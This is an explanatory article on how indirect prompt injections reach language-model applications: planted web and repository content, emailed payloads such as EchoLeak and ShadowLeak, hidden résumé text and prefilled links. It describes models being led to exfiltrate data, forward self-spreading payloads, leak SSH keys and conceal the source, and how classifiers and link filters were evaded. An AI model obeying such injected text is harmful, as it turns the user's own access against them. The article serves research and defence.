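# Passive and Active Delivery of Indirect Prompt Injections

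## Indirect prompt injection and the paper's four delivery methods

An indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a model that reads text and continues it. The attacker puts an instruction, called the payload, in a web page, an email, a code library's documentation or other material that the model will later read while working for someone else. When the attack works, the model carries out the instruction as if the user or the developer had given it.

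Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in their February 2023 paper, *More than you've asked for*, and classified attacks by how the payload reaches the model. They called an injection passive if the attacker plants the payload and relies on the target's own system to fetch it, and active if the attacker sends it to the target. Three months later they added two more categories, user-driven and hidden. Security researchers have used these four categories ever since, though not always with the same meanings.

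### How an application puts its context together

A model cannot fetch email or web pages on its own. The application around it gathers text from several places and joins it into one sequence, called the context, which is the model's entire input at that moment. In an email assistant, for example, the developer writes standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, and the user types a request for a summary of the morning's messages. The application then fetches the messages and adds them below the request. Selecting outside material in this way, by search or by similarity to the request, is called retrieval. The model then continues the sequence. If the continuation is an answer, the application shows it to the user. If it is a command in an agreed format, such as one to send a reply, the application runs the command, appends the result to the context and calls the model again.

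In *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is a set of data segments (retrieved documents, web pages, tool outputs, and stored memories). The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to read. A prompt injection places attacker-written text x somewhere in C so that the model treats x as a high-authority instruction and its response breaks the rules in s or defeats the purpose of u. The injection is direct if x is in u and indirect if x is in a segment of d.

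Direct and indirect prompt injection differ in who attacks whom. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who might type a request designed to make a customer-service bot reveal its confidential instructions. This mainly harms the developer. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who may have no access to the application but writes something that it will read. The victim is usually the user, because the attacker can do whatever the user has allowed the assistant to do.

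The effect can arise without an attacker. Greshake and colleagues cite a user who had published a critical post about Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. When the chatbot was asked to look that user up, it retrieved the post, and its replies to the user were hostile from then on.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and developers have largely solved it. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and a careless program passes it to the database as part of a query. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the user's text separately, so the database never interprets it as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs have no equivalent. A recruiter's system might instruct a model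 to score CVs and then append each CV as data. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, that line acts as an instruction. The model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, and this process doesn't distinguish the CV, as data, from the recruiter's instruction.

Modern applications mark each part of a model's input with its role, such as system, user or tool output, and vendors train their models to rank those roles. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes such labels and delimiters as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) gives one reason. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking depends more on how a text sounds than on its label. The model therefore represents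 a sentence on a web page that reads like a user's request much as it would represent an actual user's request.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) approaches the same question by measuring the distance between a model's internal states for instruction text and for user text. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, that distance rose from about 0.61 at the input layer to about 0.91 at layer 8, then shrank steadily through layer 31, the last one measured. The model loses some of its early separation between the two kinds of text as it nears its output. These numbers are suggestive at best, because they come from one small model in compressed form, and instructions and user messages presumably differ in subject and wording as well as in origin.

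Models also confuse who wrote what when nobody is attacking. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes a text and then types an offhand remark on the line below. Every model worked the remark into the edited text in some cases, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 19.0% of cases and GPT-5.6-sol in 32.0%. Putting markers around the pasted text cut those figures to 2.0% and 11.7%, and also telling the models to leave out anything beyond the markers brought both to zero. The remark asked for nothing, so the experiment measures only confusion about sources. An attacker also needs the model to obey the injected text, but can choose the wording most likely to confuse it.

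### From two methods to four

The February 2023 version covers delivery in one paragraph and one branch of a diagram. The diagram sorts attacks by how attackers inject the prompt, what control over the system they gain, what happens to the user's information, and who the target is. The injection branch has two entries, "Actively (e.g., targeted sending)" and "Passively (e.g., retrieval)". In the paragraph's examples, passive injection uses social media posts, websites that can appear in search results, or code that developers import from public repositories. Active injection uses emails that an automated spam filter or a personal assistant will process. The paragraph ends with another possibility, that attackers may trick users into pasting text into models with no retrieval capabilities.

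That last sentence considerably widens the scope of the attack. The rest of the paper concerns models connected to search engines and other tools, but if a person can enter the payload manually, a model with no connections is exposed as well.

*The Dark Side of LLMs*, an essay Kai Greshake wrote for a general audience in March 2023, discusses the same kinds of delivery without using the words "passive" or "active". It focuses mostly on planted content: web pages, social media comments for attackers who have no site of their own, and package documentation that a coding assistant loads when a programmer refers to the package. The essay also describes assistants that manage email and could forward an injection to every contact. It treats pasting as a more serious risk than the February paper did. Because the context could hold about 50 pages of text, Greshake expected people to copy poisoned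 documents into the chat, which would expose even plain ChatGPT to attack. Greshake also doubted that role labels, which OpenAI had just introduced in a format called ChatML, would fully solve the problem.

One case in the essay fits none of the four delivery methods well. Bing Chat retrieved a news article about an injection that had extracted a user's name. The article described the attack but contained no payload, yet the chatbot began to imitate the attack.

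The May 2023 version, retitled *Not What You've Signed Up For*, lists four delivery methods. In passive methods, the attacker places the payload in a public source, such as a website or a social media post, and the model retrieves it through a search query. For a code-completion tool, the source is a repository. In active methods, the attacker sends the payload to the model. The example is again an email, which a spam filter, an assistant or an LLM-equipped mail program will process. In user-driven injections, the attacker tricks the user into entering the payload. For example, a website can slip an instruction into text that a visitor copies and then pastes into ChatGPT. Hidden injections make the payload harder to notice. A small injection can direct the model to fetch a larger one from elsewhere, or the attacker can encode the text to get it past a filter or place it in an image.

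Passive, active and user-driven are delivery routes, while hidden is a property of the payload, so the four categories can overlap. A hidden payload can travel by any of the three routes, for example as invisible text on a web page, an encoded string in an email, or an unseen line in a copied paragraph. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of injections found on web pages, reports that about 87% were invisible to visitors. Those injections would belong under two of the four headings.

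Damianakis and Psounis divide concealment between delivery and construction. Under their scheme, delivery includes rendering tricks, such as white text on a white page, that hide text from people while the model still receives it unchanged. Construction includes rewriting the payload to resist inspection, for example by encoding an instruction. Both would count as hidden under the May 2023 list.

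User-driven injection is ambiguous because a third party writes the payload, as in any indirect attack, but it arrives inside the user's message, as in a direct attack. According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary, vendors' documents give text quoted in a user message no authority, the same as text on a web page. To apply that rule, a model must know which part of the message is quoted, and Panthi and colleagues found that models lose track of where quoted text begins and ends.

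### What Greshake and colleagues tested

Both versions cover delivery only briefly. The May 2023 version is organized by threat: information gathering, fraud, malware, intrusion, manipulated content and loss of availability. Its experiments mostly assume a delivery route and test what a payload can make a model do once it arrives.

For these demonstrations, the researchers built chat applications on two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. The applications had tools for searching, viewing the page open in the browser, fetching web addresses, reading and sending email, looking up contacts in an address book and keeping notes. Every tool returned content the researchers had prepared, and none could reach a real system. They set the sampling temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

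They also attacked two real products, Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot. They reached Bing Chat largely through a browser sidebar that read local files, so that no payload went onto the public web. Injection also worked on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, but it was very sensitive to the surrounding code and much less effective in larger programs. The team had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product closest to its email scenario.

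The results are transcripts and screenshots, with no success rates. The researchers argued that successes are difficult to count when an attack unfolds over a conversation, and left the counting to others. They observed that the first draft of a payload often worked, and that Bing Chat accepted prompts from a web page that it would have filtered out if a user had typed them. The February version reports failures more openly, noting that in its demonstration of data theft, text-davinci-003 often did not follow the injected instructions until the researchers changed their approach.

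These demonstrations showed that the attacks were feasible in early 2023, but they don't provide a basis for ranking the delivery methods. The tests on real products used planted content, the self-spreading email was tested only in a synthetic application, and there was no demonstration of a deceived user pasting in an injection.

### How the terms drifted

Later work kept the names of the delivery methods more faithfully than their definitions. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024) lists active, passive and user-driven injections among four indirect classes. Its passive class still covers web pages that a browser assistant reads, but it also includes text that developers of future models may scrape for training. This stretches the term considerably. A payload in the context affects one session, or more if the application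 stores it, and has no effect once the text is gone. But a payload in training data changes the model itself, and filtering retrieved pages afterwards will not remove it. The fourth class, virtual prompt injection, also involves training, with the attacker tampering with the examples that teach a model to follow instructions.

Rossi and colleagues treat "hidden" as another name for user-driven injections, and add that these can involve several steps. This merges a delivery route with a form of concealment, and it leaves no obvious place for invisible text in an email. The team chose not to test any indirect class, because a passive test would require leaving harmful content on a public page and a user-driven test would require deceiving people.

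*Breaking to Build* (Hill, Parla and colleagues, 2025) keeps the passive, active and hidden methods, drops user-driven, and presents them as a classification by source. It uses "hidden" to mean obfuscation, such as encoded text, image metadata and invisible characters. An online glossary from NHIMG uses "passive prompt injection" more loosely, for any payload in content that a system will process automatically, and names email among the carriers. An emailed injection, the standard example of active delivery, is passive by that definition.

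*When the Spec Sheet Lies*, a study of industrial compliance documents by Watson, Bücheler and Richards (November 2026), still uses the original four methods and credits them to Greshake and colleagues. Its summary narrows hidden injections to the staged kind, in which a small payload fetches a larger one. This is roughly the half of the category that Hill and colleagues left out. The experiment also redefines "active" injection as text that the experimenters add to the end of the prompt itself. A passive injection in these tests sits at a random place inside a source document, such as a supplier's safety data sheet.

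Across 3,000 trials on five models, active injections succeeded 73.2% of the time and passive ones 57.0%. The active payloads were not emailed, as the 2023 definitions might lead a reader to assume, but placed at the end of the prompt, where a user's own instruction would go. That makes them closer to direct injections. Watson and colleagues suggest that they may have done better because they were nearer to the point where the model starts writing. The gap of 16 percentage points concerns position in the context, which an attacker who sends an email does not normally control, so it does not show that emailed payloads work better than planted ones.

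## Passive delivery through planted content, and how payloads are hidden

Passive delivery takes five steps. The attacker plants the text. Someone's software indexes it, or a user opens it. A user's request causes the application to retrieve it, the application adds it to the context, and the model follows the instructions in it. The attacker directly controls only the planting, and the attack fails if any later step fails.

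### From planted text to followed instruction

Attackers have the most freedom on their own websites, where they can write in any part of a page, including parts that browsers do not display. On other people's sites they can usually add only a comment, a post or a listing, which the site may delete. Code repositories let outsiders contribute more, because anyone with an account can usually file an issue (a bug report or request) or propose a change. As *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) explains, AI agents on GitHub, the main host of public code, now sort issues, review proposed changes and write code, so they read this material as well as the repository's own files. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 500 real README files, the introductory documents of code projects, with payloads added to their setup sections. Users are likely to let an agent carry out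 setup steps without hesitation. Private document stores are harder to reach, since the attacker must first get a file into them. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, Schneier (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT in which the attacker does this by sharing a document that contains hidden white text.

Whoever runs the index controls how planted content is retrieved. A search engine has to find the attacker's page and rank it well, and Greshake and colleagues expected attackers to use search engine optimization for this. A document store usually splits files into chunks before indexing them, which can separate the payload from the text that would have matched a search query. Sometimes there is no index. In the GitHub Copilot tests, the payload was in a comment inside a software package. It took effect when a programmer opened the package and lasted until Copilot dropped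 that text from its context.

The user writes the request, and the application's search method determines which documents are retrieved, so the attacker has to guess what people will ask.

The application then controls how much of the retrieved material reaches the model, and in what form. Many applications use a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results and passes on only the best few. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) points out that rerankers favor passages that directly answer the question, so they can discard a planted passage that scored well in the initial search.

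Even when a planted injection reaches a model, the model may not follow it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* tested 100 injections from real web pages on 13 models, which were asked to summarize each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% on the server's raw response. Small models followed injections most often, at 8.0% on plain text. The paper attributes the difference between formats to markup, which lets the model see that the text was hidden, whereas in plain text the payload looks like any other sentence. In six cases, a model identified the injection and still complied.

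Those rates probably understate the danger for two reasons. HTML and raw responses are long and overflowed some models' contexts, so 20.3% of the HTML runs and 25.8% of the raw response runs ended in errors. Also, about half of the injections in the full collection are in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. Only the raw response includes headers, so some payloads probably never reached the model in the other formats.

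### The Bing Chat sidebar

The best-known early demonstration delivered its payload through an open browser page rather than through search. Microsoft's Edge browser could display Bing Chat in a sidebar and, with the user's permission, let it read the open page. Greshake published the demonstration, which hid the payload on a prepared website as ordinary text at font size zero. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to it on March 1, 2023, in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*. Any conversation with Bing Chat while the page was open, even one unrelated to the website, could expose the model to the payload, which made it try to trick the user into revealing personal information.

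Greshake and colleagues describe a session in which the user asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the user's plans and work. When the user claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link with the name encoded in the address. If the user had clicked, the attacker's site could have read the name. The payload contained instructions to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but it didn't include any of these tactics.

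This demonstration tests only what happens after the user has opened the page. The researchers planted nothing in public, so they could only simulate retrieval by search in their synthetic application. They argued that the attack would also work through real searches, citing people who had left instructions for Bing Chat on their personal pages. This evidence is anecdotal and gives little indication of how often a search would select a planted page.

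### Getting a planted payload retrieved

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested the retrieval step, which most earlier experiments had simply assumed would succeed. They studied applications that search by meaning. In these, an embedding model converts the request and every document into vectors (lists of numbers), and texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The application scores a document by the cosine of the angle between its vector v and the request's vector u:

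sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It then retrieves the highest-scoring documents, five in these experiments. A planted document is retrieved only if fewer than five genuine documents score higher. This is hard for an attacker to achieve because an instruction to ignore other material doesn't resemble a question about travel expenses, so genuine documents about travel expenses will outrank it.

The researchers used 11 standard collections, ranging from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each collection, they took 100 natural queries and added one malicious document per query. Without optimization, the malicious document never reached the top five in any collection. Putting a copy of the user's question in front of the payload helped, but unreliably. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, it worked only about 20% of the time.

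An optimized prefix of 5 to 10 tokens was enough for nearly 100% retrieval on seven of the collections. The hardest collections needed around 15 tokens, and retrieval there typically exceeded 80%. The prefix, which contains no instruction, moves the document's vector closer to the vector of the expected question, and the payload then enters the context as part of the same document. A prefix made for one payload also worked with others, raising their similarity to the question from about −0.1 to as much as 0.76.

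Questions were easier to attack when the collection's genuine documents matched them poorly, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 when the attack succeeded, and as much as 0.82 when it failed.

Preparing a prefix cost $0.21 per target question with OpenAI's or Voyage AI's cheaper embedding models, and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's. Retrieval was close to perfect with all eight embedding models, but the researchers compared them on only one collection, which consisted of financial questions. The attacker needs to know or guess which model the target uses. Prefixes made for one small open model succeeded only 10% of the time against OpenAI's, though prefixes made for OpenAI's model averaged 74% success across the eight.

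Chang and colleagues then tested the whole attack on a mailbox from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails are public. They generated ten questions that the mailbox's owner might often ask, and added one malicious email for each. The payload was an instruction to run a script that would send out the user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers. In a system that divided the work among several agents, GPT-4o, by then an old model, leaked the keys in 80% of trials when the email contained both the prefix and a copy of the question. With the prefix alone, it leaked them in 72%.

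When a single GPT-4o agent had all the tools, the same kind of attack succeeded in only 2% to 4% of trials, even though the application retrieved the email every time. The researchers suggest that dividing the work among agents removed a safeguard. The agent that ran the script received it from another agent and never saw the email or the user's question, so it had little basis for refusing. The 80% result depends heavily on how the system was organized, as well as on successful retrieval, and it comes from only ten questions, repeated five times.

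This experiment has features of both passive and active delivery. An attacker can send the email to a chosen victim, as in an active injection, but the model reads it only if a search of the mailbox retrieves it, as in a passive one.

Many real applications combine search by meaning with keyword search and then rerank the results, but Chang and colleagues tested neither step. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), combining the two kinds of search blocked every attack in the experiments that used the embedding model's internal gradients to tune planted documents. But keyword matching gives attackers something else to exploit. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker knew only two random terms from each of 162 long scientific queries. Planted documents still reached the results of a combined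 search 39.5% of the time. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) reports that earlier work bypassed the reranker, and that adding one changes how well attacks perform. The near-100% figure is best read as what an informed attacker can achieve against a simple search system.

### How common planted payloads are

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026) gives the most specific count. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. The pages were on only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (individual sites or servers) in the sample. Results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections.

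In the Common Crawl data, site operators had planted 80.6% of the injections themselves, which doesn't fit the usual picture of an outsider sneaking text onto someone else's page. Another 17.6% were in material that third parties supply to a platform, such as job postings, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. The purposes also mostly differed from those in the 2023 demonstrations. The table covers all 15,387 injections, some of which have more than one purpose.

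| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disrupt or degrade the model's work | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote products, sources, reviews or job candidates | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract confidential data | 13 | 10 |

The researchers classify disruption as offensive, but most of these injections are requests for nonsense. The most common template is a request for random numbers, which a site operator might use as a prank or to spoil the output of unwanted scrapers. Only 157 injections were attempts to make a system run commands, such as deleting files or database tables. Together with the 13 attempts to extract data, these make up about 1% of the collection. Promotion is harder to classify, since an instruction to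 praise a product can mislead a user without damaging any system.

Google also searched Common Crawl, rather than its own search index, and published the results in *AI threats in the wild* in April 2026. Its researchers matched known phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each passage, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to deter AI agents. They also found a small number of malicious injections aimed at stealing data or destroying files, and many of these looked like experiments by individual site owners.

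The often-quoted 32% rise comes from this post and refers to the relative increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, across repeated scans of the archive. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could represent a handful of pages or thousands. Google's post applies "malicious" only to data theft and destruction, but Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* also applies it to search manipulation and deterrence. The same article reports more worrying finds by the security company Forcepoint, including a payload with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

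Both scans miss a lot, because Common Crawl leaves out most social media and searches for known phrases can miss unusual wording and text inside images. Social media would also be hard to search this way. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) used a list of words and patterns to search 39,026 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found instruction-like language in 18.4% of them. These matches were not confirmed as injections. Agents there routinely share instructions, so it is hard to tell a post's intent from its form.

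Planted text can also stay in place for a long time. Among pages with injections in October 2025 that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection in the earlier copy.

### How payloads are hidden

Hiding a payload on a web page often requires no special technique. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found about 70% of its injections in places that browsers never display, such as headers, comments and metadata. Some of these placements may not be deceptive, since a header labeled for AI systems is a reasonable place to leave a message for a bot. Styling that hides text from readers is better evidence of an intent to conceal. Of 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements, the paper found that 2,703 were hidden, 236 were visible, and the rest were removed or unreachable. The usual methods of hiding text were matching its color to the background,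 covering it with something else, and placing it outside the visible area.

Text that is hidden from people on one site may be visible on another. GitHub removes styling that would hide parts of a README, but *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* notes that package registries and documentation sites may apply it when they display the same file. Most agents receive the source text, so they read all of it, including any parts hidden from people.

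Greshake and colleagues also demonstrated a staged injection. In their synthetic application, a user asked about Albert Einstein, and the model retrieved a mock Wikipedia page with an instruction hidden in a comment. The instruction was to search for a keyword, and that search returned the second payload, which made the model talk like a pirate. The first payload took up 34 of the 1,865 tokens in the context, or about 1.8%. In *Compromising LLMs*, a later conference talk, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) said that about 1% could be enough.

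Staging lets the attacker keep the planted text short, while the second payload can be long and conspicuous because the user never sees it. But staging adds another retrieval that can fail, and it works only if the model can search or open web addresses.

Encoding hides what a payload means, though the encoded text may still be visible. Greshake and colleagues gave Bing Chat an instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and asked it to decode the text. To their surprise, the model also followed the decoded instruction. Even a filter built on a simple language model might miss such a payload, because it might not be able to decode it. Encoding doesn't help a payload get retrieved. An encoded string doesn't resemble a user's question, so the readable text around it presumably has to match the query.

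If the model can run code, an attacker can hide a payload even more thoroughly by supplying a program that outputs the real instruction. A filter that checks the input beforehand then receives only encrypted text. Greshake and colleagues proposed this method but did not demonstrate it. They did test payloads in images and had some success steering LLaVA, a small open model that accepts pictures. They had no access to the version of GPT-4 that could read images, and they left making such payloads less visible to future work.

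Greshake's 2023 puzzle for ChatGPT's browsing feature, shown in the same talk, combined several kinds of concealment. It presented a short string that encoded an instruction to open a web address. The server at that address showed its content only to OpenAI's crawler, so a person using an ordinary browser could not see what ChatGPT received. Common Crawl would also miss a payload served this way, which is one reason *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* presents its count as a lower bound.

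## Active delivery by email and other channels, and delivery through the user

In active delivery, the attacker chooses a recipient and sends the payload to a place that the recipient's software reads, such as an inbox. The channel's filters check the message first. If it gets through, an assistant, screening tool or other LLM application eventually adds it to a model's context. Whether the attack succeeds then depends on the model, as it does for a payload planted on a web page.

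Some LLM email applications run without any action by the user. An LLM-based spam filter has to read every message to classify it, so the payload reaches the filter's model even if the recipient never opens the email. A mailbox assistant, however, usually reads a message only when the user asks it for something.

Sending a payload lets the attacker choose the victim and, to some extent, the timing. For example, an email about the annual budget can arrive in the week when the recipient is working on the budget. But the email has to get past filters that don't apply to web pages, and it leaves a copy of the payload in the mailbox with a sender's address. This is a small risk for an attacker who uses a disposable address. It is a larger risk for a job applicant who hides a payload in a résumé, because the résumé is useless without a real name.

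### Attacks on email assistants

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues tested an email that spreads itself like a computer worm. Their synthetic assistant read a message containing the payload, looked up the contacts in the user's address book, and sent the payload to them. If those people also had assistants reading their mail, each assistant could do the same. Every later victim would receive the payload from an acquaintance, which would remove much of the attacker's risk of being traced.

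The test showed that a model would forward the payload, but not how far the payload would spread or whether it would work on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the researchers could not test.

Copilot later proved vulnerable to emailed payloads. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox for sensitive information and hide it in a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

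EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) removed the need for a click. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, built a working version in January 2025. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the attack email read like ordinary instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so it got past Microsoft's injection classifier. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The payload made Copilot pick out the most sensitive information in its context and add it to the web address of an image in its answer. Browsers load images automatically, so displaying the answer was enough to send the data out.

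Two more safeguards failed. Copilot removed external links from its answers but missed those written in one particular format. The page blocked images from unapproved domains, so the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. The email also instructed Copilot not to mention it, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

The attack that Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak* is "zero-click" in that nobody has to open the email or follow a link. They do assume that the victim consults Copilot at least occasionally, because somebody has to ask a question that brings the email into the context. The attacker could therefore choose the victim but not the exact moment, and could steal only what the context then contained, such as the chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved.

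Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on June 11, and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions made the agent collect data from the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might show no trace of it. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August 2025, and there was no evidence of real victims.

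### How often emailed payloads succeed

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) measured success rates through a public competition. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails to a simulated assistant. Their basic goal was to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address without the user's permission. The attacker's email was always in the context on two of the four levels, while on the other two it had to rank among the ten emails most relevant to the user's question to be included. The assistant ran on Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, both small and now old models, with various defenses.

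In the first phase, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded completely:

| Stage reached | Submissions |
|---|---:|
| Submitted | 371,000 |
| Retrieved | 362,000 |
| Retrieved and not detected | 180,000 |
| Assistant also tried to send an email | 7,200 |
| The address was also correct | 6,100 |
| The content was also correct | 3,000 |

About 4% of the undetected submissions made the assistant try to send an email, compared with about 19% of the 183,000 that a defense detected. Payloads strong enough to influence the model were apparently easier to detect, and many that looked harmless had no effect.

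The overall rate understates what a persistent attacker can do, because it counts every failed attempt. On the level that required stealing a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat GPT-4o-mini when it was protected by a text classifier, and 16.6% beat it when all the defenses were combined. Across the levels, successful teams failed an average of 89 times before beating the classifier and 506 times before beating an LLM judge. They received feedback on every attempt and faced no penalty for failing. A real attacker could hardly send one employee 500 suspicious emails unnoticed, but practicing on their own copy of the product might serve the same purpose. In the second phase, which had stronger defenses, no team beat all the defenses combined on GPT-4o-mini.

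The 98% retrieval rate is weak evidence of how often retrieval would succeed in a real mailbox. Two levels guaranteed retrieval, the mailbox held only a small set of synthetic emails, and participants knew the search settings.

The competition also complicates the finding by Watson and colleagues that payloads work best at the end of the prompt. GPT-4o-mini was hardest to attack on the level with only two emails, where the payload came last. But that level also had the shortest context, and Abdelnabi and colleagues found that longer contexts helped attackers, so the effects of position and length are hard to separate.

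The researchers replayed attacks from the competition on later models and counted only whether the model made the forbidden call. GPT-5 mini made it in 47% of cases and GPT-5 with high reasoning in 22.8%. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on patterns in the successful ones. These worked 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. Nobody refined the new attacks after a failure, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

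### Hidden text in résumés

Job applications provide the best evidence of what people actually send. An applicant chooses the employer and submits a file that screening software will read, so this is active delivery even without email. Greshake demonstrated the idea in 2023 with the project Inject My PDF. According to Hackaday's *Get That Dream Job, With A Bit Of Text Injection* (2023), the project added tiny white text to a résumé, overlaid several times. The Bing sidebar then answered yes when asked whether to hire the applicant. Other added text made the summarizing tool QuillBot write about puppies.

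Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their detector looked for text hidden from readers, then asked an LLM whether the text was an attempt at manipulation. It flagged 2,030 résumés in total, with a rate of 1.19% in a collection of recent applications and 0.91% in a collection going back to 2019.

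The paper treats this as a lower bound, but its checks leave both overcounting and undercounting possible. Manual review suggested that about 14% of the detector's flags were false alarms. The researchers also inspected 100 résumés that two detectors had cleared and found no hidden text, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 3%, which would exceed the reported prevalence.

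More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction, only hidden keywords, such as skills, or descriptions of experience. Applying the paper's percentages to its counts gives roughly 140 résumés with an instruction, or about one in 1,400 of all those studied. Hidden keywords are an old trick against keyword search, and the study found them in résumés from 2019, before LLM screening was common. The 1% figure therefore measures hidden text in general, most of which would not count as indirect prompt injection in the 2023 sense.

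Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* describes the trend as accelerating quickly, but its data are less clear. In the older collection, the share of flagged résumés rose from between 0.6% and 0.8% to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the other collection, the estimated number of flagged résumés still grew because more people were applying. The Independent reports that the staffing company ManpowerGroup found hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés its new AI system scanned, while the hiring platform Greenhouse put "resume hacks" at 1% of applications.

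Whether such text helps an applicant depends partly on how many others use it. In controlled experiments by Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), subtle self-promotion that added no new qualifications reliably improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed when many did. If only about 1% of applicants hide text, the practice is still rare enough to fit the case where it helped.

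### Delivery through the user

Greshake and colleagues described user-driven injections in which a website alters the text that a user copies from it. They also described a lure in which the attacker promotes a prompt as something fun to try and writes the instructions in a language the victim may not understand.

Both methods require the victim to copy and paste. A link can reduce this to one click, because most major assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address and open with the text already entered. Microsoft (2026) found companies putting such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompt contains a request for the summary the user expects and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this to its memory, it may favor the company in later conversations on other topics.

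In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 real businesses, including one that sells security products. Free tools for making the buttons were available online. The researchers did not report how many people clicked or how often an assistant saved the instruction. They said results varied between assistants and over time, and they could no longer reproduce some of the behavior reported earlier.

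Attackers can also use the same kind of link to steal data. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an attack that used one to pass a prompt to Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. TechRepublic's *How 'Reprompt' Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that a single click let the attacker take over the session and extract personal information, and that Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026. Varonis later found a similar attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, which can access the same company information as the employee using it.

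It is debatable whether these injections are still indirect. They are direct under the definition that Damianakis and Psounis use, because they appear in the user's message. But the same paper assumes that the attacker in a direct injection is the user, who is the victim here.

When a user pastes text, a model could look for the boundary between the user's question and the quoted material. A prefilled link leaves no such boundary, because the payload and the request for a summary arrive as one message, and nothing in the wording shows that the user didn't write it. The application, however, can know that the text came from a link.

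### Where the routes meet

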